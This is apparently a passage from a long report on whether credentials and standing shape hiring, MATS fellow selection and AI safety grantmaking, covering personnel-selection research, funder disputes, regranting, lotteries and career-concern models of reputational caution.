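Suppose applicants score 0, 1 or 2 points for contests and, independently, 0, 1 or 2 for an interview, with each score equally likely. Performance equals the contest points plus three times the interview points, but the employer weights them equally and hires anyone with a total of at least three. Everyone hired with one contest point must have two interview points, so they perform at 7. Those hired with two contest points have either one or two interview points, so they perform at 5 or 8, an average of 6.5. Among those hired, people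 with more contest points perform worse on average, even though contest points predict better performance among applicants. The employer should give contests less weight, but not ignore them.

The two studies at the Centre for Effective Altruism mostly avoid this problem because they included rejected applicants, unlike comparisons among the staff of an AI company or among MATS fellows.

An organisation can employ many people with PhDs without preferring them, if many of its applicants have one. In a 2019 survey, more than 45% of effective altruists had a graduate degree. Comparing the success rates of applicants with and without PhDs is more informative. If one in ten applicants with a PhD gets a job and only one in a hundred without one does, the PhD predicts success even if the employer ignored it. But it may not improve the prediction once the employer has tested the same ability directly,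 just as a computer science degree adds little evidence about someone who has already shown that they can write the code.

### What research on hiring has found

Psychologists have studied far more hires than effective altruists have. They usually measure a hiring method by its validity, the correlation between candidates' scores on it and their later job performance. For years the standard summary was a 1998 review by Schmidt and Hunter, which raised the observed correlations to correct for range restriction. In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (2022), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued that such corrections had often been much too large.

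Reviewers had based the size of their correction for range restriction on studies that tested applicants and then followed the ones who were hired. Range restriction can be severe in those studies because employers may have used the test to choose people. But about 80% of studies tested existing employees who had been hired some other way, so their results usually needed little correction. Reviewers applied the large correction to every study, which made many hiring methods look better at predicting performance than they were.

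*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared the old and new figures. The last column below converts each new figure into the chance that the better-scoring of two candidates is the better worker, assuming scores and performance both follow a bell curve. Choosing by coin toss would give 50%.

| Method | 1998 validity | Revised validity | Better scorer is better worker |
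|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
| General mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 52% |

In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same planned questions and interviewers score the answers the same way. Work tests are no longer ranked as the best predictor of good work, but they still predict it far better than years of experience. No method is very accurate alone, which is a reason to combine several.

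The revised table has no figure for education. Schmidt and Hunter had put the validity of years of education at only 0.10, but an employer in AI safety is more likely to care about where someone studied and what they did there than about how many years they spent studying.

Evidence from economics suggests that the place may matter more. *Subjective Evaluations and Stratification in Graduate Education* (Bai, Esche and colleagues, 2022) found that graduates of the most famous American universities were twice as likely as other applicants to get into a top-ten PhD programme. After the PhD, they were also much more likely to become assistant professors in top-ten departments. This is consistent with admissions committees using a real sign of ability, since these graduates had already got through a tough selection at 18. However, other committees decide who gets those jobs, and they may also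 have been impressed by the university's name. Economics is a long-established field with an orderly job market, so the finding carries over to AI safety only loosely.

Critics dispute the revised figures. Some pointed out that range restriction can matter even in studies of existing employees. Sackett and colleagues agreed, but thought it mattered only when employers had hired a tenth of applicants or fewer using something very similar to the test under study, a combination they considered implausible for the average study. MATS meets the first condition, since it makes offers to well under a tenth of its applicants. Other critics complained that the new estimates mostly omit the correction instead of improving it, and don't account for job complexity. A 2016 update of the older review handled range restriction in yet another way, and found structured and unstructured interviews about equally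 good. Some hiring managers in effective altruism have concluded that this research offers little practical guidance.

Validities also vary a lot around these averages. The middle 80% run from 0.18 to 0.66 for structured interviews and from about 0.21 to 0.45 for work tests, so a badly planned interview can predict performance less well than a decent work test. In *Talent*, Tyler Cowen and Daniel Gross argue that much of the pessimism about interviews comes from studies of unskilled interviewers filling ordinary jobs, and that a gifted interviewer can beat the average. That may well be true, but employers can't easily tell whether they are gifted interviewers if they never find out how the people they rejected would have done.

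### What predicts ratings at MATS

The closest thing to such a study in AI safety is *MATS fellow selection*, the analysis of admissions data from May 2026. It has no named author, but someone at MATS, or working with its staff, almost certainly produced it to plan the autumn 2026 admissions. It uses applications and mentors' ratings that MATS would hold privately, and it mentions a step handled by "Sanyu". MATS's staff profile *Sanyu Rajakumar* says that a person of that name runs the application process. MATS has an interest in showing that its process works, but several of the findings are unflattering.

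MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* compares mentors' rankings with the scores that language models gave to applications for experimental research. An applicant counted as ranked if at least one mentor or research team put them on its list of people to take. When one ranked applicant was compared with one unranked applicant, the ranked one had the higher score 82% of the time across the whole pool, and 68% of the time among applicants who reached the mentors. The 82% figure overstates how well the score predicts mentors' choices, because the score had kept most low scorers from reaching a mentor. The 68% figure probably understates it, because the applicants who got through had similar scores.

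Mentors' ratings of fellows during the programme are a better check on the score than mentors' rankings, because even a perfect match with the rankings would show only that the score agreed with the mentors. A standard coding test did badly when checked against those ratings. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* gives results for three programmes.

| Programme | Chance that an admitted applicant outscored a rejected one | Correlation with mentors' later ratings |
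|---|---|---|
| Seventh | 71% | −0.11 |
| Eighth | 70% | −0.18 |
| Ninth | 78% | +0.02 |

The coding test predicted who got in but not who did well, and the analysis recommends dropping it or giving it less weight. There is good evidence for giving it less weight but weaker evidence for dropping it, because Google's contest winners showed the same pattern. Fellows with poor coding scores were presumably admitted for other strengths. For summer 2026, MATS sent 14 people through to the mentors because of their coding scores. Mentors ranked five of them, but none of the 14 lowest-scoring applicants who had got through in the normal way. MATS could learn more by admitting a few promising people without looking at their coding scores and seeing how they do.

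MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* examined the coding test together with education and other features of the application. No feature, including level of education, strongly predicted ratings in all three programmes. Together the features accounted for 8% to 34% of the variation in ratings, which is probably an overestimate because each programme had only 55 to 67 fellows with enough data. With about nine features and 55 fellows, random numbers would be expected to account for roughly 17%. The paper concludes that admissions can screen out people who are unlikely to succeed, but that fine distinctions among the top fifth of applicants are largely guesswork.

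The most promising signal was a reviewer's score for an applicant's publication record. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* reports that the score helped predict both mentors' ratings and whether fellows later published. A paper is a sample of past research, so this fits the wider finding that samples of work tend to predict good work better than general qualities do. But reviewers scored publications in only two of the three programmes with ratings, and people who have published before may simply be more inclined to publish again.

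MATS found that in its ninth programme, fellows with a referee at an AI safety organisation had an average rating of 7.65 out of ten, against 7.31 for the rest. Those with a referee from academic machine learning averaged 7.18, against 7.67 for the rest. These differences are small, come from 86 fellows and, like the figures on rankings, don't test calibrated references.

MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* compared the language models' scores with results on a take-home test designed by Anthropic, rather than with mentors' opinions, and found almost no correlation (0.05). Only 87 people took the test, and all of them had already passed several filters, so the correlation among all applicants could be much higher.

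Mentors' ratings are a doubtful measure of good work. Mentors rated fellows on subject skill, carrying out research, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its aims, but the four ratings mostly rose and fell together, as they would if each mentor had formed one overall impression. The averages stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 from the sixth programme to the ninth, which gives little support to Kidd's statement that ratings had risen, at least for these programmes. They also don't show whether Habryka was right about a decline, because mentors may judge each group of fellows against the others in it.

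## Whether funding follows standing and avoids the unconventional

Someone who wants to found an organisation or do independent research has to convince a funder instead of an employer. Critics within effective altruism and AI safety say funders back people they already respect and avoid ideas that might embarrass them. Funders mostly reply that they lack staff and good proposals.

### Who has the money

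Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest for people seeking grants or jobs in grantmaking, gives rough figures for the other funders.

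| Funder | Recent giving | How it finds projects |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Over $1 billion expected in 2026 | Mostly its own searches, plus some open calls |
| Longview Philanthropy | About $177 million in the first half of 2026 | Mostly its own searches |
| Macroscopic Ventures | Up to $100 million in 2026 | Mostly its own searches; leaves most proposals unanswered |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $20–40 million planned for 2026 | Applications, judged by part-time recommenders |
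| Lightcone Commons | About $20 million in its first round | Applications, judged by part-time evaluators |
| Long-Term Future Fund | About $6 million a year in the past | Applications, judged by part-time managers |

The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, may soon change this picture. It plans to give away $1 billion in 2026, but much of that is for causes other than AI safety.

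Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, likens AI safety funding to a monopsony, a market with only one buyer. Lewars says that Coefficient Giving gives at least ten times as much to AI safety as almost any other funder, although Longview's recent growth has narrowed that gap. Many grantees couldn't find another majority funder if Coefficient Giving dropped them. Lewars has sat in strategy meetings where people asked "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?", so its tastes can shape projects before anyone applies. Lewars advises donors and manages a fund, and admits an interest in persuading people to spread their money around.

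In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving conceded that other donors could correct its blind spots. It had been slow to recognise that better AI models made technical safety research more worthwhile, and was glad that the smaller AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had been making its own grants in the meantime. It also said it could typically offer outside donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grant from Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give. One reason was that Good Ventures turned down some projects that Coefficient Giving's staff thought outstanding.

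Extra funders might not make funding much more secure. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz have much of their wealth in AI. So do the AI company employees whom many people expect to become the next big donors. A crash in AI companies' valuations could hurt all of them at once.

### What funders say about track record

Coefficient Giving responds to proposals, renews and expands earlier grants, and creates new organisations by identifying a gap and headhunting a founder to fill it. Its recruitment post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) says it has moved towards headhunting and closed an open call for proposals to make time for this. This shift probably favours founders its staff already know of.

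Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind later in 2026, giving founders it doesn't know another way to seek funding. It asks them for their track record, relevant abilities and vision. Any one of several strengths would particularly interest it, such as technical ability, experience of founding something or a record of spotting talent. Degrees aren't on the list. People who have no organisation yet can apply for grants of $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea. Coefficient Giving reasonably wants more evidence for larger grants, and for those above $20 million it looks for a "world-class founding team" or an organisation with a strong record.

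Its biggest recent grants have gone to people with high standing in their fields. It approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation under the veteran safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, and recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. It also approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, who has won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, to set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It made that decision 12 days after their first conversation. A Fields Medal is poor evidence that someone can run an institute, but it may matter more here that other mathematicians are likely to listen to a medallist.

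Some smaller funders also publish what they look for in applicants. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for about $10 million of projects on countries other than the US and China, has a section on this and says the first application should take under an hour.

### Hits-based giving

In *Hits-based Giving* (2016), Coefficient Giving's best-known statement of principle, Holden Karnofsky compared philanthropy to venture capital, where a few enormous successes can make up for many failures. Karnofsky then ran the organisation, which was called Open Philanthropy at the time. It was willing to support work with a more than 90% chance of failing if success would do enough good. He expected some of the best opportunities to lack strong evidence or expert agreement, since other funders would already have taken the obvious ones.

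But the essay didn't tell funders to ignore standing. It recommended backing strong leaders with few conditions over paying unremarkable people to carry out a plan the funder liked. A huge grant to a well-known researcher with a difficult agenda fits that advice. Turning down a promising idea because it looks strange would conflict with it.

How a fund combines its evaluators' opinions also affects which unconventional ideas it supports. Managers at the Long-Term Future Fund have scored applications from −5 to +5 and funded those whose average passed a threshold, which was 2.9 at one point. With that threshold, they would fund a project that three managers each scored 3, but reject one that two managers gave the top score of 5 and the third scored −2, because its average would be 2.7. The Survival and Flourishing Fund deliberately favours projects that at least one recommender is excited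 about. This is closer to the hits-based ideal, but it gives less protection against a harmful project with one enthusiastic supporter.

### The complaint from an unsuccessful applicant

Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied the US Congress for AI safety laws. In a 2025 series of posts, he estimated that about three people were researching US AI governance for every one advocating for it. He thought this was backwards, because researchers had already produced a dozen good ideas that nobody was drafting into bills or pressing on legislators.

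Green-Lowe blamed this partly on who makes the grants. Among the AI safety staff of five funders (Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund), he found about four people with academic-style backgrounds for every political advocate, and nobody who had made grants at a philanthropy outside effective altruism. He suspected that former researchers found research easier to appreciate and were friendly with the people doing it.

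His own organisation had failed to get money from any of the five and had suspended its work. He therefore had a motive to find fault, but he also had rejection letters to quote. Open Philanthropy had praised the group's policy ideas, doubted its "political aptitudes" and found its lobbying record too weak, without giving any scores or benchmarks. It had published criteria for governance grants, including track record, strategic judgement and cost-effectiveness, but said it weighed them "holistically". The Long-Term Future Fund sent a form letter. One Survival and Flourishing Fund recommender, who wasn't a Washington insider, admitted to "mainly deferring to what DC people told me".

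The three-to-one ratio isn't proof of bias, because donors in the US get better tax treatment for gifts to research charities than for gifts to lobbying groups. Open Philanthropy cited this as one reason for its especially high bar. These cases also don't show that funders favor conventional prestige, since Green-Lowe also described the rejection of a senior director at the Brookings Institution, a famous Washington think tank, who had more than 15 years' experience as an advocate. If standing decides who gets money, it must be standing among people the funders know. The recommender's reliance on contacts in Washington is better evidence for that than the staff survey, because it shows how one decision was made.

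Coefficient Giving has since hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington, so it may now be better able to judge lobbying groups.

### What Good Ventures stopped funding

In 2024 Good Ventures withdrew from several causes that together made up less than 5% of its annual giving. People in the movement named wild animal welfare, the welfare of shrimp and other invertebrates, and digital minds (whether AI systems could matter morally). Moskovitz explained that he had to defend grants as well as pay for them, and didn't want to spend limited energy on causes he wasn't convinced by. He still doubted, for example, that insects deserved attention that could go to chickens or pigs. He also worried about retribution for his political work. Fear of controversy was therefore only part of the explanation, along with limited energy and doubts about the causes themselves.

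Oliver Habryka thought the effects went far beyond 5% of the budget. He said Good Ventures had also cut off organisations for their association with unwelcome ideas, even when they did good work on something else. By his account, grantees who took weird, controversial or right-wing positions would get less and less money until they understood, without being told, to avoid them. He listed more than a dozen people who had shaped AI safety or the rationalist community, including Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and believed none of them could get Open Philanthropy funding for the work they considered most important. Habryka warned that some of this was speculation, and he had a stake in the matter because his own organisation was among those he said could no longer get funding.

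Another critic thought Open Philanthropy had held back people who wanted to explain the dangers of AI to policymakers, on the grounds that they were too inexperienced. The critic conceded that some of this gatekeeping might have prevented harm.

Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance, publicly corrected several of these claims. Good Ventures had said it wasn't the right funder for some right-of-centre AI policy advocacy, but it didn't, as Habryka had claimed, reject everything "even slightly right of center". Many of its grantees worked with Republicans, and Muehlhauser's team recommended other conservative projects to other donors. He said millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available for this work, but his team had found few projects good enough despite years of searching.

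Habryka replied that other donors couldn't fill the gap, because Good Ventures supplied about 95% of the money Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser said this was untrue, including for his own team. Habryka also thought Muehlhauser never met most of the people who could do good conservative policy work, partly because of Open Philanthropy's earlier choices. This is hard for a funder to check. If people don't apply because they expect to be turned down, the funder sees only a shortage of good applications.

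Moskovitz accepted Habryka's description of a chilling effect among Open Philanthropy's staff. He said he hadn't intended it and would try to reduce it.

Later events have weakened the strongest version of Habryka's case. In October 2025 Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures would again consider work on digital minds, and a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy projects case by case. Habryka had guessed, very tentatively, that Redwood Research couldn't get Open Philanthropy's money if it tried, but Redwood has since received one of the largest grants in the field. Moskovitz is also among the first backers of Lightcone Commons, a funding platform that Habryka launched in 2026, which would be unlikely if Moskovitz punished his critics. But grantees with less standing than Habryka may still think it safer to keep quiet.

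### Three explanations for the same rejection

A funder may turn down an unknown researcher with a strange idea because it prefers well-known people, fears embarrassment, or lacked the time to find out whether the idea was good. These explanations make different predictions about other cases.

| If the main cause is | Unknown person, uncontroversial idea | Well-known person, controversial idea | After the funder hires more evaluators |
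|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for standing | Rejected | Often funded | Little change |
| Fear of reputational harm | Funded if good | Rejected | Little change |
| Shortage of evaluators | Often rejected or unread | Often funded | More unknown people funded |

The people on Habryka's list were well known and had controversial ideas. If he was right about them, neither a preference for standing nor a shortage of evaluators explains why they couldn't get money. Fear of reputational harm would explain it, but so would a judgement that their current work wasn't worth funding. The Good Ventures withdrawals show that a donor's discomfort can rule out funding for a whole cause, regardless of who applies.

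There is more evidence for a shortage of evaluators. Peter Favaloro, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, agreed with a critic that it had made too few technical safety grants for a year or two. He blamed a lack of staff, partly because it was hard to hire technical grantmakers. He had since hired several, and the organisation's spending on safety, security and field-building doubled in 2025. Coefficient Giving still describes staff time as the main limit on its impact. In its recruitment post, it estimates that a new grantmaker would move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million.

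Those figures show why small grants to strangers are at a disadvantage even if nobody is biased. A grantmaker who moves $30 million a year moves about $120,000 per working day. Suppose a $50,000 grant to an unknown researcher takes two days to investigate. The grantmaker could have moved $240,000 elsewhere in that time, so the small grant has to do almost five times as much good per dollar to be worth investigating. At $100 million a year, it has to do 16 times as much. This assumes that money is plentiful and that good larger grants are available. The Long-Term Future Fund does make small grants to unknown researchers, but it has the equivalent of about one full-time worker and is looking for new leaders.

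A commenter who had served as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund doubted that a shortage of staff could explain everything, and named five organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that could each use another $10 million. The commenter argued that the fund had less experienced people move millions of dollars after a month or two of work. If they did this well, the commenter reasoned, Coefficient Giving could surely do the same, and if it was too hard for them, the fund was doing harm. A team leader at Coefficient Giving replied that some grantees wanted money from other sources, and that some could spend more usefully, but not usefully enough to meet its bar. The team leader's other two reasons did concern staff time. Some grantees were waiting in a queue, and others had asked for more money too soon after their last grant for staff to look again.

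Funders also say they see too few good proposals. Favaloro was surprised by how few excellent technical projects were ready to fund. Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* reports that most of the activities it would like to support attract no promising applications. But whether an application looks promising depends on who reads it, and funders also rely on signals when they choose readers. The team leader said that recent graduates could become good grantmakers and named four examples. Another commenter pointed out that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford.

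On this evidence, known applicants probably have an advantage more because evaluators are scarce than because of snobbery, and the donor's discomfort explains why some causes have struggled however talented their applicants were. Nobody has measured how much these funders prefer standing for its own sake, which would require showing evaluators the same proposal under different names.

### What studies of science have found

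Huber and colleagues ran that experiment with a scientific paper in *Nobel and Novice* (2022). They used a finance paper written by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, a little-known young researcher. They invited more than 3,300 researchers to review it for a journal, and over 500 did. Some reviewers agreed to take part before seeing any name, and were then shown the paper with only Smith's name, only Inoua's, or neither. Of these reviewers, 23% recommended rejection when they saw Smith's name, 48% when they saw no name, and 65% when they saw Inoua's.

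The paper was the same each time, so the names caused the difference, which shows that a name can sway experts even when they have the work in front of them. But the experiment used only one paper, and a Nobel laureate is an extreme case of standing. The result also transfers imperfectly to grants. A reviewer can judge a finished paper without knowing who wrote it, but a funder is paying for work that doesn't exist yet, and the applicant's past record is reasonable evidence of how it will turn out. The study doesn't show how much weight funders should give to names.

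Funding can also create standing. *The Matthew Effect in Science Funding* (Bol and colleagues, 2018) compared young researchers who had narrowly won a grant from a large Dutch programme with those who had narrowly missed one. Applicants so close to the threshold should be about equally good, so later differences between them probably come from the grant. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners collected more than twice as much research money as the narrow losers, a gap of about €180,000. Bol and colleagues found no evidence that the winners pulled ahead because of work they did with the first grant. Part of the gap arose because losers applied less often afterwards, so reviewers' preference for past winners can't explain all of it.

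AI safety probably works similarly, since later funders can take a first grant as evidence that somebody has already vetted the person. The effect could be larger there, because there are fewer funders and they know each other. The Long-Term Future Fund could test this by tracking applicants who scored just above and just below its threshold.

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau and colleagues, 2016) shows that standing and novelty are separate problems. In a real grant competition at a leading medical school, each of 142 expert evaluators was randomly assigned 15 of 150 proposals. Highly novel proposals, which combined topics that earlier papers had seldom put together, got lower scores. The evaluators didn't know who had written the proposals, so neither the applicant's fame nor the evaluator's fear of being linked with a controversial person could have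 caused this. Hiding applicants' names in AI safety would therefore do little to help unconventional ideas.

The study didn't follow what became of the proposals, so the novel ones might have deserved their lower scores. Boudreau and colleagues thought it more likely that experts misjudge ideas far from what they know. They also found that evaluators were harsher on proposals close to their own expertise. This is some evidence against Green-Lowe's theory that former researchers go easy on research, although medical scientists judging neighbouring topics have a very different task from grantmakers comparing a think tank with a lobbying group.

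### Written rubrics

Green-Lowe wanted funders to publish a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. He had once reviewed grants for homelessness services in about 30 counties, using a rubric that gave a programme up to three points for enrolling clients in health insurance and up to eight for providing as many homes as it had promised. Applicants could largely work out their own scores. Green-Lowe found several foundations with formal criteria, although a Long-Term Future Fund manager he asked had doubted that any functional fund in the world had them.

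AI safety has few outcomes as easy to count as homes. One grantmaker worried that if a rubric rewarded meetings with congressional staff, lobbyists would hold pointless ones. Green-Lowe proposed scoring the quality of the meetings as well, but someone has to judge quality, which brings back much of the subjectivity he wanted to remove. He would also let grantmakers overrule the score if they explained why in writing.

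Rubrics would help applicants most by showing them how well they meet funders' expectations. Green-Lowe said that if he had known what donors expected in 2023, he might well have turned the job down, which would have saved donors about $2 million. But rubrics might not reduce the advantage of standing. He suggested that funders list the kinds of experience they want in a team and award points for each, which would turn a preference for credentials into a rule. The Dutch programme gave applicants formal review scores, and past winners still gained an advantage. A public rubric would at least let outsiders see how many points applicants get for having worked at a famous employer, and argue for fewer.

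### Regranting

Regranting spreads decisions among more people. Manifund, a funding platform, gives individuals a budget and lets them choose the grants. Its 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better spent than a professional's last $100,000, because each person knows a few good projects that a foundation would miss.

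Manifund's main success story is Timaeus, which received $143,000 from four regrantors in 2023 and later merged with Resolution. Manifund values that early stake at $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it has spent on regranting in total. But it measures success by Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution. That grant shows that the regrantors spotted something the largest funder would later like, which is useful, but not that the research has made AI safer. Manifund also chose its examples knowing how they had turned out.

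Some smaller grants are better evidence. Neuronpedia got its first funding, $2,500, from a regrantor, and researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic now use its tools to study the inside of AI models. Another regrantor paid $7,200 for five weeks of Rob Long's research on AI consciousness, the sort of subject that Good Ventures declined to fund the following year. Long later founded an organisation that has raised more than $2 million. A grantmaker responsible for $30 million a year could hardly have justified spending time on grants this small.

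Standing still matters in regranting, because somebody has to choose the regrantors. Two of the four regrantors who backed Timaeus were Ryan Kidd and Evan Hubinger, a prominent safety researcher at Anthropic. Manifund has also given budgets to less connected people, such as Joel Becker, who made the grant to Long and later joined METR.

*Lightcone Commons* (2026), Habryka's announcement of the platform, describes a similar arrangement for larger donors. The platform recruits evaluators "with strong track records", pays them 2% of what they recommend and doesn't veto their recommendations. Donors decide whose advice to follow. By late November, Lightcone Commons had decided the grants in its first round. Its evaluators aren't all new to the job; in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi mentions taking part in the Survival and Flourishing Fund four times before joining. When a new platform uses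 the same evaluators as an earlier one, applicants get another chance at funding but are less likely to get a different opinion.

### Lotteries

A lottery chooses among applicants without regard to their standing. New Zealand's Health Research Council uses one for its Explorer Grants, which are meant for unconventional research. Reviewers check that each proposal is viable and could transform its field, and the council draws the winners at random from those that pass. AI safety funders could do the same with small grants, after removing any proposals that might do harm.

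Whether this is wise depends on how well evaluators can recognise a hit. Suppose 100 proposals pass the check, one is worth 100, the rest are worth 1 each, and there is money for ten. A lottery has a 10% chance of including the best proposal and averages a total value of about 20. Evaluators with a 50% chance of including it would average about 60. A funder who believes in hits-based giving and trusts its own judgement should therefore prefer choosing proposals itself to using a lottery. If its judgement is no better than chance, its choices would also average about 20, and a lottery would take less work.

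AI safety funders don't know which of these describes them, and a small lottery could help them find out. A funder could score its applications as usual, use some of its money to fund a random selection of those it would narrowly have rejected, and a few years later compare their results with those of the projects it narrowly chose. It would have to judge the work itself, since later funding might only reflect the standing that the first grant conferred.

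## Why standing could make a person more cautious

Some economic models predict that people with high standing will take fewer risks, even though they find it easier to get jobs and money and so should be able to recover from a failure more easily than anyone else. In these career-concern models, people choose projects partly for how the results will affect what others believe about them, because their future jobs and pay depend on those beliefs. The work itself serves as the signal, whereas Spence's applicants acquire a signal before they start work.

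### How a result changes a reputation

Suppose competent people succeed at a risky project 60% of the time, and everyone else 30% of the time. A safe project, such as a small extension of somebody else's paper, turns out the same whoever does it, so it reveals nothing about their competence. A person's reputation is the probability observers assign to that person being competent.

If a hundred newcomers with a reputation of 50% all try the risky project, 30 competent people and 15 others succeed, while 20 competent people and 35 others fail. Observers therefore put the chance that a newcomer is competent at 67% after a success (30 in 45) and 36% after a failure (20 in 55). If a hundred established people with a reputation of 90% all try it, 54 competent people and three others succeed, while 36 competent people and seven others fail. An established person's reputation therefore rises to 95%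 after a success and falls to 84% after a failure.

On average, neither group's reputation gains nor loses. The newcomer has a 45% chance of rising to 67% and a 55% chance of falling to 36%, which averages to the original 50%. The established person has a 57% chance of rising to 95% and a 43% chance of falling to 84%, which averages to the original 90%. The average would match the starting point with any other numbers too, because if observers could predict that a risky project would lower someone's reputation on average, they would have lowered it already.

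So a person who cares only about their average reputation, and knows no more about themselves than observers do, has no reason to avoid risk. Any model that explains why experts are cautious needs a further assumption.

One possible reason is that people know more about their own competence than observers do. If reputation is the probability observers assign to someone being competent, a newcomer who knows they are competent can expect a risky project to raise theirs from 50% to 54.5% on average. A competent established person can expect to go from 90% to only 90.3%, because observers are already fairly sure of their competence. They gain less than the newcomer from taking the risk, but still have no reputational reason to avoid it. An established person who privately believes they aren't competent, however, expects to fall from 90% to 87%, and would rather do something safe.

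### Jobs that depend on a threshold

Reputation matters mostly because of what it lets people get or keep, and a job is usually all or nothing. Suppose the established person holds a post that they lose if their reputation falls below 85%. A failure lowers it to 84%, so a risky project gives them a 43% chance of losing the post. A success raises it to 95%, which gains them nothing because they already have the post.

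Now suppose another employer offers a job to anyone above 65%. A newcomer who sticks to safe projects stays at 50% and never gets the job. A risky project gives them a 45% chance of getting it, and if the project fails, they still have no job.

| Reputation at the start | After success | After failure | What one risky project can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 36% | 45% chance of gaining the job |
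| 90% | 95% | 84% | 43% chance of losing the post |
| 97% | 98% | 95% | Nothing |

In this example, people just above a threshold are the most cautious. Someone loses the post after a single failure only if they start between 85% and about 91%. Someone at 97% could fail three times in a row and keep it.

The newcomer would choose the risky project even if they privately knew it had only a 10% chance of working, since a small chance of the job is better than none. If the project's failure could hurt other people, a field might prefer that newcomers were more cautious.

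If the established person's employer makes the post secure, the 85% threshold disappears. Their reputation still moves to 95% or 84%, but they keep the job either way. Their career no longer gives them a reason to prefer either project, so a mild interest in the risky idea, or a belief that it would do some good, is enough to make them choose it. Academic tenure is roughly this arrangement, and there are data on what scientists do once they have it. A grant that lasts several years should work the same way until renewal approaches. Security only removes a reason for caution, whereas hoping for a promotion that required a reputation of 94% would give the same person a positive reason to gamble.

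Some thresholds also change depending on how good the competitors are. *Does the Middle Conform or Compete?*, which models innovation in markets, distinguishes these thresholds, such as rankings and awards, from fixed ones, such as accreditations. In the model, the type of threshold affects which producers risk innovating. A PhD is close to a fixed threshold, while a fellowship with limited places is closer to a ranking. The standard for the fellowship rises when other applicants improve, so somebody who avoids risks may still be overtaken.

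### A higher bar for the well regarded

*Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025) derives caution among highly reputed experts without relying on any thresholds. In its model, an expert sees private evidence about a risky option and recommends either that option or a safe one. The client always follows safe advice, and is more likely to follow risky advice if the expert has a good reputation. If the client tries the risky option, everyone sees whether it worked and revises the expert's reputation. Otherwise the reputation doesn't change.

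The expert recommends the risky option if its chance of success is above a break-even point. This point equals the loss from failure divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from success. If every point of reputation is worth the same, the newcomer stands to gain about 17 points or lose 14, and breaks even at a 45% chance of success. The established person stands to gain about 5 or lose 6, and breaks even at 57%. Reputational conservatism means that the better-regarded person needs stronger evidence to recommend the risky option.

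The established person loses less from failure than the newcomer does (6 points against 14), but their bar is higher because their gain from success has shrunk even faster. Lukyanov and Vlasova prove that the bar rises with reputation whenever gains and losses change in roughly this way. The result depends on that assumption, and in their counterexample success becomes so much more rewarding at high reputations that the bar falls. They also emphasise that clients act on a respected expert's advice more often, which exposes more of that expert's failures. But in their equations, the chance that the client acts cancels out of the break-even point, so this greater exposure doesn't raise the bar.

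An appendix tries to derive the assumption from a standard statistical model, but the derivation contains a mistake. It implies that people who start with better reputations end up with worse ones than other people after a failure. Under Bayes' rule, which the model uses, they still end up with better ones, as when the established person falls to 84% and the newcomer to 36%. The assumption is true for these two people, but the appendix doesn't show that it is typical.

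The higher bar may also matter less than it seems to. Each person's bar, 57% for the established person and 45% for the newcomer, equals the success rate that observers already expect from someone with that person's reputation (90% and 50% respectively). Each of them therefore avoids only projects that are less promising than other people would assume. If well-regarded people also have better ideas, they could face a higher bar and still start just as many risky projects.

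An employer who wants more risk-taking can pay a bonus for success. In the example, a bonus worth about three points of reputation would lower the established person's bar from 57% to 45%. Stricter vetting reduces the number of risky projects that go ahead but doesn't change what people propose, because in this model a veto doesn't affect the proposer's reputation.

Lukyanov and Vlasova also sketch a two-period version of their model, in which an early success helps the expert later. They simulated experts with reputations of 20%, 50% and 80%. Compared with the one-period model, the expert at 20% was bolder, the expert at 50% behaved about the same, and the expert at 80% was more cautious. On this account, people take more risks while building a reputation and fewer once they have one.

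### What reputation is worth, and what happens to failures

*Reputation, Risk, and Visibility* (Lukyanov, 2025), another paper from the same year, starts from the fact that a risky project doesn't change a person's reputation on average. So if every point of reputation is worth the same, career concerns alone don't make anyone cautious. People avoid gambles if the first points are worth more than later ones, because a gamble then lowers the average value of their reputation. They seek gambles out if the last points are worth the most, perhaps because only the most admired researchers get to run their own institutes.

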